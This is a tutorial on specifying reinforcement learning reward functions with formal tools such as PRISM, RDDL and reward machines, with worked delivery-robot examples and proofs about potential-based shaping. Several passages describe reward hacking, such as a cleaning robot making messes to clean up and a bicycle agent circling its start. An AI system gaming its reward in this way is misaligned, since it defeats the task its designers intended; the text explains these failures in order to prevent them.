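# Specifying reward functions in formal modelling languages for reinforcement learning

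## Rewards, policies and formal specifications

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Engineers have used it for game playing, robot control, industrial processes and the later stages of training language models. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which is calculated by a rule called the reward function. Over many attempts the agent adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward. It gets no other description of its task, so a mistake in the reward function leads it to learn the wrong behaviour.

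Many designers write the reward function by hand in ordinary code and judge it by watching the trained agent. Others use formal modelling languages: probabilistic models, automata, temporal logics, and programs that mix computation with physics. Every expression in these languages has exactly one mathematical meaning, so software can compile a requirement into rewards and check the result for some kinds of error before training starts.

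### States, policies and returns

A delivery robot must collect a parcel and then reach the depot, without ever entering a wet corridor. From the parcel, the route to the depot takes 2 steps through the wet corridor and 6 steps if the robot stays dry.

The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) builds it from a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for where runs begin, and a function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function completes the model. For the robot, a state is its position and whether the parcel is on board, and the actions are moving to a neighbouring position or standing still. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The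 agent usually does not know these probabilities and has to find out about them by acting.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns to every state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. Following a policy produces a trace, the recorded sequence of states or events in one run. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

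The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability.

A plausible hand-written reward for the robot is +10 for arriving at the depot with the parcel, −5 for entering the wet corridor, and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9, and counting from the moment the robot has the parcel, the wet route returns −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, and the dry route returns 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.90. The optimal policy therefore takes the dry route, as required, but with any penalty below about 3.10 it would take the wet one. The requirement was that the robot never enter the wet corridor, but this reward function allows the reward for reaching the depot sooner to outweigh the penalty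 for entering it.

A formal specification can state directly that something must never happen. It is written in a language with precise semantics, so a trace either satisfies it or does not (or, in some languages, satisfies it to a stated degree). In the notation that Jothimurugan and colleagues use, the delivery task is close to English: eventually parcel, then eventually depot, and always not wet. The natural score for a policy is the probability that its traces satisfy the formula. If the robot's moves never fail, the dry route scores 1 and the wet route scores 0, with no constant to tune.

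Learning algorithms still need rewards, so a person or a program has to translate the specification into a reward function. A translation is faithful if every reward-optimal policy is also optimal for the specification. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Jothimurugan and colleagues give a reward of 1 after the last step if the trace satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise. This translation is simple and faithful, but it is often hard to learn from because the agent gets no reward until it happens to complete the whole task. Designers respond with reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. The tutorial criticizes ordinary reward design for using the same few constants both to state the task and to guide the learner towards it.

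### The robot that makes messes

The best-known example of a bad reward comes from Russell and Norvig (1995), who warned in a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence* against scoring a cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up, because a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up again. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) applied the example to reinforcement learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describing an office robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and so may make more messes to clean up.

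Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each mess it cleans, each mess takes one step to clean, γ is 0.99, and the office starts with three messes. Cleaning all three and then stopping gives a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or 2.97. Cleaning all three and then alternating for ever between a spill and a clean-up gives about 51.2. A learning algorithm that works perfectly will find the spilling policy, because the reward function ranks it higher.

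Russell and Norvig advised measuring how clean the floor is, which they admitted is harder than weighing the dirt. This approach can also fail in a different way. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for not seeing any messes might simply close its eyes. The formula may describe clean floors correctly, but the fault is in how the robot's observations connect it to the actual floor. They list formal verification among the possible defences, mainly against faults such as a software bug in the code that computes the reward, and they do not expect it to catch everything, which seems right. A tool can test the reward function against a requirement such as "no policy gains by making a mess" in a model of the office, but the designer still has to think of the requirement, and the model has to include the possibility of spilling things.

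### Rewards that need memory

A Markovian reward depends only on the current step, but many ordinary tasks need a non-Markovian reward, which also depends on earlier history. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of an agent that must travel from one place to another and then come back. Halfway along the path, the right reward depends on which leg of the journey the agent is on, and this cannot be determined from its position alone. The delivery robot has the same problem if its state records only its position, because the reward for arriving at the depot should be 10 if the robot has already visited the parcel and 0 otherwise.

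The solution is to add the missing history to the state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) did this by hand in one of the experiments in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Klassen (2016) describes the experiment in lecture slides of the same title. An agent on a grid had to pick up numbered flags in order, so the experimenters added the flags collected so far to the state. For the delivery robot, a single bit is enough. For longer requirements, an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur, can record the necessary history. Combining it with the environment gives a product model in which the reward is Markovian again.

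Work on formal modelling languages often uses three techniques to check formal descriptions. Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a model for a violation of a property. Theorem proving derives the property from axioms in steps that a computer can verify, and it also works for systems with infinitely many states. Runtime monitoring attaches a program to the running system that reads its events and reports whether the specification holds so far.

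### Which changes to a reward are harmless

People who translate requirements into numerical rewards end up adjusting the numbers, and some adjustments change what the agent learns to do. The delivery robot's reward illustrates the main cases. The figures below are returns from the moment the robot has the parcel, with γ = 0.9, and include the return for standing still forever.

| Change to the reward | Wet route | Dry route | Standing still | Best |
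|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (+10 delivery, −5 wet corridor) | 4.00 | 5.90 | 0 | Dry |
| Everything doubled | 8.00 | 11.81 | 0 | Dry |
| Only the delivery reward doubled | 13.00 | 11.81 | 0 | Wet |
| −1 added to every step | 2.10 | 1.22 | −10 | Wet |
| +2 added to every step | 7.80 | 15.28 | 20 | Standing still |

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by that constant, so the order of policies stays the same. Scaling one component can change the order, because it changes the rate at which the agent trades that component for others. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a household example with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Cleaning the attic and bedroom is then worth the same as cleaning the kitchen alone, but if the bedroom's reward is reduced to 1.5, the kitchen alone is worth more. Scaling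 functions that preserve the sign of each component, such as those in work on hybrid systems, can still change the order in this way, since every reward in the example stays positive.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step can change which policy is optimal when episodes end. If a task never ends, the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. If an episode ends after n steps, the constant adds c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which depends on n. A negative constant then favours short episodes, and a positive one favours long ones. The penalty of 1 per step in the table is not unusual. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) illustrates reward functions with +10 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. A step penalty is a sensible way to make an agent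 finish quickly, but it is part of the task, and for the delivery robot it is enough to make the forbidden shortcut optimal.

### The shaping theorem

Shaping adds rewards that vary from state to state, so it could go wrong in more ways than adding a constant can. The standard cautionary example dates from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

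Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that rules this out. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might express how close the state is to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The theorem is that the MDP with the added rewards has exactly the same optimal policies as the original, whatever function Φ is.

The proof needs only the sum of the additions along a trace s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, each discounted like any other reward:

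[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, so the sum reduces to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the episode ends in sₙ and the potential there is zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to zero as n grows, and the sum tends to −Φ(s₀). In both cases the total depends only on the start state, not on what the agent does. Every policy's expected return from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies cannot change. The argument works from any starting state, which completes the proof. It also shows that a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal, by the same margin.

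The 1999 paper instead subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to its reward plus the value of the best action afterwards. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) credit a similar result to Evan Porteus in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

For the delivery robot, let the potential be minus the number of steps needed to reach the depot without crossing any more wet floor. The potential is then −6 at the parcel, −1 in the wet corridor and 0 at the depot. The six steps of the dry route earn additions of 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and the two steps of the wet route earn 5.1 and 1.0. After discounting, each route's additions total 6. The returns become 11.90 for the dry route and 10.00 for the wet route. The gap is still 1.90, as it was before shaping, so the large addition for entering the wet corridor gives the wet route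 no advantage over the whole run.

### What the theorem requires

The potential at the end of an episode has to be zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why with an example in which the agent can enter either of two goals from the same state. One goal has reward 100 and potential 10, and the other has reward 0 and potential 1,000. If the starting state has potential 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Grześ adds that removing the shaping reward from the final step does not help, because the same problem can arise one state earlier. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain intuitively that shaping adds a potential on one step and subtracts it on the next, so a potential added on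 the last step is never subtracted.

The failure can occur with only one goal. If the delivery robot's depot has a potential of 10, the wet route returns more than the dry one (18.10 against 17.22) because the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is larger for the shorter run. The margin of 0.88 is the same as in the table's row for −1 on every step, because giving every state a potential of 10, including the depot, adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to each step. Adding a constant to every reward is potential-based shaping that breaks the rule about endings.

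Time limits complicate the rule. Grześ asks for zero potential at whatever state a run ends in, even if it ends because of a time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, treat a timeout as an interruption and keep the ordinary potential there. They accept a small error, which after n steps is at most γⁿ times the largest absolute potential. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, that factor is about 0.04. This seems reasonable for long episodes, but with γ = 0.9 and a limit of six steps the factor would be 0.53.

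The shaping term must also use the same γ as the learner. If a designer omits γ and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the dry route still wins with the potential above, by 10.59 to 9.90. Doubling the potential should be harmless, but without γ it makes the wet route win by 15.80 to 15.28. The potential should also stay fixed during training, although *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews an extension to changing potentials. This extension requires each shaping term to use the old state's potential as it was when the agent left that state, and the new state's potential as it was when the agent arrived.

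Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other form of addition may make the learned policy suboptimal unless the designer makes further assumptions about the MDP. Bahrpeyma explains that this means only that no other form is safe for every possible set of transition probabilities, not that all other bonuses are harmful, as readers sometimes think. A designer who knows more about the environment may be able to use other forms safely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the transformations that preserve optimal policies.

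The theorem also explains the cleaning robot example. If Φ is minus the number of messes on the floor, a reward of 1 for each mess cleaned, with no penalty for messes made, rewards every rise in Φ and ignores every fall. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that such a bonus has a positive sum over any closed loop along which the potential varies. In their grid tasks, shuttling between two neighbouring cells yielded about 2.0 in discounted bonus, the same order as the reward for reaching the goal, and none of the 20 agents they trained with such a bonus learned the task. If the cleaning robot also receives a penalty of 1 for each mess it makes, the reward becomes Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which equals the shaping term F plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). By the theorem, F does not affect the optimal policy, so the robot in effect receives a small penalty at every step for each mess still on the floor, which is very nearly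 the measure Russell and Norvig recommended.

### The same optimum, a different education

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can affect how quickly a learner finds that policy. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a simple learner that keeps a table of action values, shaping has the same effect as starting the table at the potential function Φ instead of at zero, provided that the learner picks actions by comparing values within a state. Φ therefore acts as a first guess about how good each state is. Ng, Harada and Russell noted that the ideal guess is the true optimal value function, since the learner then has to learn only a value function that is zero everywhere. A learner can correct a poor guess, but only after extra time and mistakes.

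Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials for reward shaping using PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on a 9 × 9 grid crossed by a strip of lava with a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. Agents whose potential followed the shortest walkable path learned faster than agents without shaping. Agents whose potential was the straight-line distance to the goal did not learn detectably faster, and they died in the lava more than twice as often early in training.

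The rule about endings helps to explain the deaths. If potentials are negative and the final one is zero, dying raises the agent's potential to zero, which produces a shaping bonus. Halfway along the path, a step into lava earned about +0.5 in shaping, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. The bonus cancels out over a whole episode, but early in training the agent's estimates do not yet cover whole episodes. The delivery robot would have the same incentive if entering the wet corridor ended its run. That step would earn 6 in shaping, against 1.5 for the first dry step, and after the penalty of 5 it would still yield 1, nearly as much as the dry step. The full return would be 1 for entering the corridor and 11.90 for the dry route, so the optimal policy would still keep to the dry floor, but the robot might enter the corridor many times before it learned to avoid it.

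## Rewards declared inside a model: PRISM and RDDL

The delivery robot's returns are easy to work out by hand, but larger problems need software that takes a description of both the environment and the reward. The languages PRISM and RDDL describe both in one model. PRISM is the input language of the PRISM model checker, which calculates probabilities and expected rewards over all possible behaviours of a model. RDDL, the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language, comes from research on automated planning, and the tool pyRDDLGym turns RDDL files into training environments.

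### The delivery robot in PRISM

A PRISM model consists of modules. Each module has variables, whose values make up its state, and commands, which change those values. The following model describes the delivery robot from the moment it has the parcel. The robot cannot turn back or stand still on the way, which keeps the model short.

```
mdp
const double c;     // charge for entering the wet corridor

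module robot
  // 0 = parcel, 1 to 5 = dry floor, 6 = wet corridor, 7 = depot
  pos : [0..7] init 0;

  [detour]   pos=0         -> (pos'=1);
  [shortcut] pos=0         -> (pos'=6);
  [walk]     pos>0 & pos<5 -> (pos'=pos+1);
  [walk]     pos=5 | pos=6 -> (pos'=7);
  [stop]     pos=7         -> true;
endmodule

label "wet"   = pos=6;
label "depot" = pos=7;

rewards "cost"
  [detour]   true : 1;
  [shortcut] true : 1;
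  [walk]     true : 1;
  [shortcut] true : c;
endrewards
```

A command consists of an action name in square brackets, a guard, an arrow and an update. The guard is a condition that must hold before the command can run. In the update, `pos'` is the new value of `pos`. At position 0 the guards of two commands hold, so in an MDP the policy chooses between them. Updates can also have probabilities. The command `[detour] pos=0 -> 0.9:(pos'=1) + 0.1:(pos'=6);` would describe a slippery floor where the robot slides into the wet corridor one time in ten.

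The block at the end is a reward structure, and PRISM's *Costs and rewards* describes the syntax. An item such as `[walk] true : 1` gives a reward of 1 to every `walk` step from a state that satisfies the guard, which here is always true. An item without square brackets is a state reward, so `pos<7 : 1` would give 1 for each state the robot passes through before the depot, which adds up to the same total step cost. If several items match, PRISM adds them, so the step into the wet corridor costs 1 + c. PRISM also calls costs "rewards", and each query specifies whether to maximise or minimise them. A model can have several reward structures, such as one for time and another for energy.

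PRISM's *Reward-based properties* lists the available queries. These are some of them, with their results for the robot when c is 5:

| Query | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `R{"cost"}min=? [ F "depot" ]` | Lowest expected cost of reaching the depot | 6 |
| `R{"cost"}<=6 [ F "depot" ]` | Is the expected cost at most 6 under every policy? | False |
| `R{"cost"}max=? [ C<=3 ]` | Highest expected cost in the first three steps | 7 |
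| `Pmax=? [ F "wet" ]` | Highest probability of ever entering the wet corridor | 1 |

### How large the penalty must be

The wet route costs 2 + c and the dry route costs 6. PRISM allows a designer to leave c undefined in the model and run the same query for a range of values:

| c | Wet route | Dry route | Cheapest policy | Highest probability of entering the wet corridor among cheapest policies |
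|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | Wet | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Either | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | Dry | 0 |

An optimal policy is certain to meet the requirement only when c exceeds 4. PRISM can export an optimal policy, which in simple cases lists one action for each state, as PRISM's *Strategies* describes. At c = 4, `detour` and `shortcut` tie at position 0, and the list may contain either one, depending on how the software breaks ties. A designer who got `detour` might conclude that the reward function was correct, but an agent trained on the same rewards could learn the shortcut.

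The last column of the table comes from a stronger check, which covers all the cheapest policies instead of one. The designer first asks for the lowest cost, which is 6 when c is 4 or more, and then uses it as a bound in a query of the kind found in PRISM's *Multi-objective properties*:

```
multi(Pmax=? [ F "wet" ], R{"cost"}<=6 [ C ])
```

This query returns the highest probability of entering the wet corridor among policies with an expected total cost of at most 6. The result is 1 at c = 4 and 0 at c = 5. A result of 0 means that the reward function faithfully expresses the requirement in this model. With the slippery `detour` command above, no policy is completely safe, so the result must instead match the lowest probability that any policy can achieve, which is 0.1. At c = 5, the lowest expected total cost is 5.6, and the check with that bound returns 0.1, so the reward function passes.

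Trained agents are rarely exactly optimal, and a designer can allow for this by loosening the bound. If the bound is 6 + δ and c is above 4, a policy can take the wet route with probability up to δ/(c − 4), capped at 1. With δ = 0.5, this limit is 0.5 at c = 5 and 0.05 at c = 14. A penalty barely above the threshold therefore gives little protection, and it also makes the check sensitive to rounding. At c = 4.001, an error of 0.001 in the bound can change the result from 0 to 1.

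The query can also produce a false alarm. Suppose the robot could wait beside the parcel at no cost. A policy that waited forever with probability 1/7 and otherwise took the wet route would have an expected cost of 6 at c = 5, so the check would return 6/7. Adding `P>=1 [ F "depot" ]` as a third objective excludes policies that might never deliver the parcel. PRISM's multi-objective queries accept only rewards on actions, so the model above does not use the state reward `pos<7 : 1` to assign step costs. Storm, another model checker that reads PRISM models, also supports multi-objective queries.

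### Signs, discounts and infinite costs

PRISM requires non-negative rewards for every query that adds them up, so these queries cannot use the robot's original reward, which combines a bonus and a penalty. Mark (2017) asked about this in the PRISM forum thread *Negative reward*, and the PRISM developer Dave Parker replied that rewards can be summed if they are all negative, but not if their signs are mixed. Adding a constant to every reward would remove the negative numbers, but this can make standing still optimal, as it did for the robot with +2 per step. Restating the task as costs avoids that problem but produces a different reward function, and the designer has to find its thresholds again.

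Discounting is a recent addition to PRISM. In March 2022, Mohammad Abdulaziz asked in the forum thread *Discounted rewards and infinite time horizon in PRISM* which part of the source code to change to get it. PRISM 4.11, released on 9 October 2026, supports discounted rewards for MDPs, with queries such as `R{"cost"}min=? [ F{discount=0.9} "depot" ]`. At this discount, the dry route costs about 4.69 and the wet route 1.9 + c, so the threshold for c falls from 4 to about 2.79. The check should use the same discount as the learner, because at c = 3 an undiscounted check would find the wet route optimal, although an agent training with γ = 0.9 would prefer the dry one.

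The documented multi-objective queries have no discount option, but a designer can imitate discounting by making the run end with probability 0.1 after every step. On average, this multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step that precedes it. Ending runs early also makes the robot less likely to reach any given place, so the resulting probability means little beyond whether it is zero.

PRISM also defines a policy's expected reward up to the goal as infinite if the policy reaches the goal with probability below 1. A developer confirmed in the same thread that this applies even if every reward is 0. If the robot had a 1% chance of breaking down on either route, both routes would have infinite expected totals and the query could not rank them. Adding up rewards until either delivery or breakdown would make the totals finite, but a breakdown would then leave out the remaining steps and lower the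 total being minimized, so it would need its own penalty.

When PRISM calculates the reward accumulated before reaching a goal, it also leaves out the goal's own state reward. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, prints a simplified four-state model in which survival is a state with a reward of 1 and a loop back to itself. The best policy gives a survival probability of 0.86, but the obvious reward queries give other values. The total reward is infinite because the loop earns 1 for ever. The reward up to survival is infinite because the patient may die, and the reward up to either survival or death is 0 because the survival state's reward is left out. Only a query for the state reward at a fixed time, such as `I=2` for two steps, gives 0.86. Gross's results are unaffected because they come from direct queries about the probability of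 survival, but a designer who copied the reward block and maximised the reward could easily get a meaningless answer.

### Checking a trained policy

A model checker has to deal with every state of the model, and the number of states grows very quickly. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the children's board game Orchard as an example. A small version with two kinds of fruit has 90 states, and the full game has around 22,500. Giving the delivery robot 20 parcels, each either delivered or not, would turn its 8 positions into about 8.4 million states.

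*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) avoids part of this problem by checking a single trained policy. The tool can turn a PRISM model into a training environment, so the agent learns in the same model that Storm later checks. After training, COOL-MC starts from the initial state, queries the policy for its action, and adds only the states that action can lead to, repeating this until it finds no new states. Because the policy fixes the action in each state, only the random transitions remain, and Storm can calculate the probability of any outcome. This is more reliable than estimating it from sampled runs, because the calculation covers every possible run, with only a small numerical error. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes the tool as still working this way.

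The 2022 experiments ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Environment | States in the full model | States under the trained policy | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | Probability of falling into the water | 0.18 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | Probability of running out of fuel | 0 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | Expected time to a collision | 470.73 |
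| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | Expected time to a collision | Failed |

The savings vary widely. The taxi's policy visits about 3% of the states, but in the 10 × 10 collision task the policy can still reach 93% of them. The number of transitions in that task fell from 119 million to 29 million. Storm had run out of memory on the full model but could finish on the reduced one.

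COOL-MC shows only how one trained policy behaves, and training again with the same reward function may produce a policy that behaves differently. The multi-objective check covers every optimal policy but needs the full model.

If the full model is small enough, the two approaches work well together. Gross's main sepsis model has 717 states and 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and its probabilities come from about 17,000 patient records. Over all possible policies, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751. The trained policy reached the maximum, but this is weak evidence that the reward alone would have led an agent there, because Gross first trained the network to copy an optimal policy and then replaced any suboptimal action during training with an optimal one. The fluid dose of the previous four hours was the policy's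 most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross warns that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust earlier dosing instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a policy can be optimal in the model and still do badly with real patients.

All of this requires a model of the environment, and a poor model can give misleading results. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021), Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues trained an agent to cross a 6 × 6 grid while a learning adversary tried to collide with it. The agent received −1 per step, 100 at the goal and −100 for a collision. They used PRISM to check the agent in four set-ups, two of them with potential-based shaping. Only the agent whose potential used the distance to the goal had any chance of reaching it, with a probability of 0.1 within 100 steps. The team concluded that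 none of the set-ups was safe.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's training results. The highest possible return is 91, so an agent that reaches the goal 10% of the time can average at most 9.1 per episode. This agent averaged about 22.6 over its 2,000 training episodes and 29 at the end. Part of the difference may arise because the PRISM model had only 36 states, one for each position of the agent, and left out the adversary's position.

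### RDDL and pyRDDLGym

PRISM's ordinary variables are Booleans and integers, so a designer has to round quantities such as speeds and angles. RDDL, which Scott Sanner introduced in 2010, also allows real numbers. It lets the designer write one formula for any number of objects, and a reward can have either sign. With the syntax in pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description*, the robot's reward could look like this:

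```
types { place : object; };

pvariables {
  WET(place)  : { non-fluent, bool, default = false };
  C           : { non-fluent, real, default = 5.0 };
  at(place)   : { state-fluent, bool, default = false };
  move(place) : { action-fluent, bool, default = false };
};

reward = -1.0 - C * (sum_{?p : place} [move(?p) ^ WET(?p)]);
```

Variables in RDDL are called fluents. Non-fluents are constants, state-fluents describe the current situation, and action-fluents are the agent's choices. The symbol `^` means "and". A true statement counts as 1 in arithmetic, so each step lowers the reward by 1 and a move into a wet place lowers it by a further C. A separate block gives the rule for each state variable's next value, and a termination block can end the episode at the depot.

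An instance file lists the actual places, which of them are wet, the starting position, the time limit and the discount factor. The same reward formula works for a building with one wet corridor or fifty. *pyRDDLGym* (Taitler, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2022) includes an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours. The reward adds 1 for every live cell and subtracts 1 for every cell the agent switches on, whatever the size of the grid.

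pyRDDLGym reads the two files and replaces each general variable with one variable per object, so `at(place)` becomes a separate variable for every place. The result is an environment with the Gym interface, which most reinforcement learning software can use. Calling `reset` returns the starting state. Calling `step` with an action makes pyRDDLGym check the action, calculate the next state and the reward, and test whether the episode is over. In the code in pyRDDLGym's *Getting Started*, `step` returns separate flags for a terminal state and a run cut short, a distinction that matters for potential-based shaping. pyRDDLGym was the official evaluation system for the reinforcement learning and planning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

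The checks are much weaker than PRISM's. pyRDDLGym rejects circular definitions, and during a run it tests conditions called state invariants, which should hold in every state. It tests them only in the states that the run happens to visit. Several details can also surprise a designer:

- A designer might write "never enter a wet place" as an action precondition. By default, as Taitler and colleagues explain, pyRDDLGym responds to a violation by printing a warning, substituting a default value for the action and carrying on. The agent loses a step but gets no penalty, so it may never learn to stop choosing the forbidden action.
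- Each sum needs its own brackets. Without them, the documentation warns, the parser may silently compile a different formula from the one intended.
- The discount factor in the instance file is available to the learning program, but nothing forces the program to use it.

The cart-pole example in the 2022 paper seems to contain a contradiction. In this standard task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The termination block ends the episode when the pole tilts too far, but the state invariants require that this never happens. Under the documented rules, an ordinary fall would therefore also count as a design error.

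Taitler and colleagues also provide a planner that improves its actions using gradients, which requires smooth functions. It replaces a comparison such as a > b with the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b)/τ)), where τ controls the sharpness. If a is less than b by exactly τ, the comparison is false, but the planner gives it a value of about 0.27. The planner therefore optimises a slightly different reward from the one in the file, so a designer should score the resulting plan with the original formula.

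Both languages calculate rewards from the current step, so the designer has to write any memory a task needs into the model by hand, as variables such as `carrying` and rules to update them.

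## Rewards as state machines: reward machines and the Runtime Monitoring Language

A reward machine is a small automaton that reads events, outputs rewards, and keeps the memory a task needs outside the model of the environment. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) argue that there is little reason to hide this structure from the learner, since somebody has to program the reward function anyway.

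### A machine for the delivery robot

A reward machine has a finite number of states. At each step it reads the set of events that have just occurred, and its current state and these events determine the next state and the reward. Entering a terminal state ends the episode. The events come from a labelling function, a separate piece of code that examines each move in the environment. For the delivery robot, the events are `parcel`, `depot` and `wet`, and the machine looks like this:

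| Current state | Events | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | `wet` | Failed (terminal) | 0 |
| Looking | `parcel`, not `wet` | Carrying | 0 |
| Looking | Anything else | Looking | 0 |
| Carrying | `wet` | Failed (terminal) | 0 |
| Carrying | `depot`, not `wet` | Delivered (terminal) | 10 |
| Carrying | Anything else | Carrying | 0 |

Suppose the robot starts beside the depot, walks through it, takes the dry route to the parcel and comes back the same way:

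| Step | Event | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `depot` | Looking | 0 |
| 2–6 | None | Looking | 0 |
| 7 | `parcel` | Carrying | 0 |
| 8–12 | None | Carrying | 0 |
| 13 | `depot` | Delivered | 10 |

The robot enters the depot twice, but only the second visit earns a reward. The product model makes this reward Markovian by using pairs (s, u) as its states, where s is the environment's state and u is the machine's. After action a, the probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) is P(s′ | s, a) if the events in that move take the machine from u to u′, and 0 otherwise. With 8 positions and two working machine states, the robot has 16 pairs to learn about, which any ordinary learning algorithm can handle. A designer can also write the machine as a second PRISM module and check the product.

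This machine ends the episode if the robot enters the wet corridor, so there is no penalty to set. From the parcel, the dry route still returns 5.90 and the wet route returns 0. Discounting can still make a faster but riskier route optimal. If the corridor were wet only 30% of the time and the robot could not tell in advance, the shortcut would return 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 on average, so the optimal policy would use it.

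### From formulas to machines

Drawing a machine by hand is laborious for longer tasks. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) lets the designer write a list of pairs instead, each with a reward and a formula. The agent receives the reward at every step where the trace so far satisfies the formula. The formula can be a regular expression, which describes a pattern of events using sequence, choice and repetition. It can also be written in temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), which has operators such as "eventually" and "always".

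The translation has two steps:

1. Existing software turns each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine whose only output is whether it accepts the trace so far. For temporal logic, the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but Camacho and colleagues report that the tools work well in practice.
2. The reward machine runs all the automata side by side. Its state is the list of their states, and its output is the sum of the rewards whose automata currently accept.

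Camacho and colleagues prove that the resulting machine gives the same rewards as the list of pairs. If the automata have m₁, …, mₙ states, the machine needs at most m₁ × … × mₙ states.

The proof does not show that the designer chose the right formulas, and it is easy to forget that the agent receives the reward at every satisfying step. Suppose a designer writes the robot's original rewards as two pairs:

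- 10 : eventually (`parcel` and eventually `depot`)
- −5 : the latest step is `wet`

The automata have three and two states, so the machine has at most six. Once the robot has delivered the parcel, the delivery formula stays true whatever happens next. Unless something ends the episode, the robot receives 10 at every later step, which at γ = 0.9 makes a delivery worth 100. The wet route then returns −5 + 0.9 × 100 = 85 and the dry route returns 0.9⁵ × 100, or about 59, so the optimal policy goes through the wet corridor. This regular expression avoids the problem:

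(not `parcel`)* `parcel` (not `depot`)* `depot`

The star stands for any number of repetitions. Only traces that end with the first delivery match the expression, so the robot receives the reward once. Camacho and colleagues had to add a clause to their formula for the same reason in their example about fetching coffee for an office.

### Shaping from the machine

To give the learner more frequent rewards, software can compute a potential from the machine automatically. Camacho and colleagues treat the machine as a tiny MDP in which the agent can make any event happen at will. The value of a machine state is then

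v(u) = max over events of [reward + γ v(next state)]

For the delivery robot, v is 10 for "carrying", 0.9 × 10 = 9 for "looking" and 0 for both terminal states. They set the potential to −v, which gives the following shaped rewards:

| Step | Original reward | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneventful step while looking | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Picking up the parcel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneventful step while carrying | 0 | 1 | 1 |
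| Delivery | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Entering the wet corridor | 0 | 9 or 10 | 9 or 10 |

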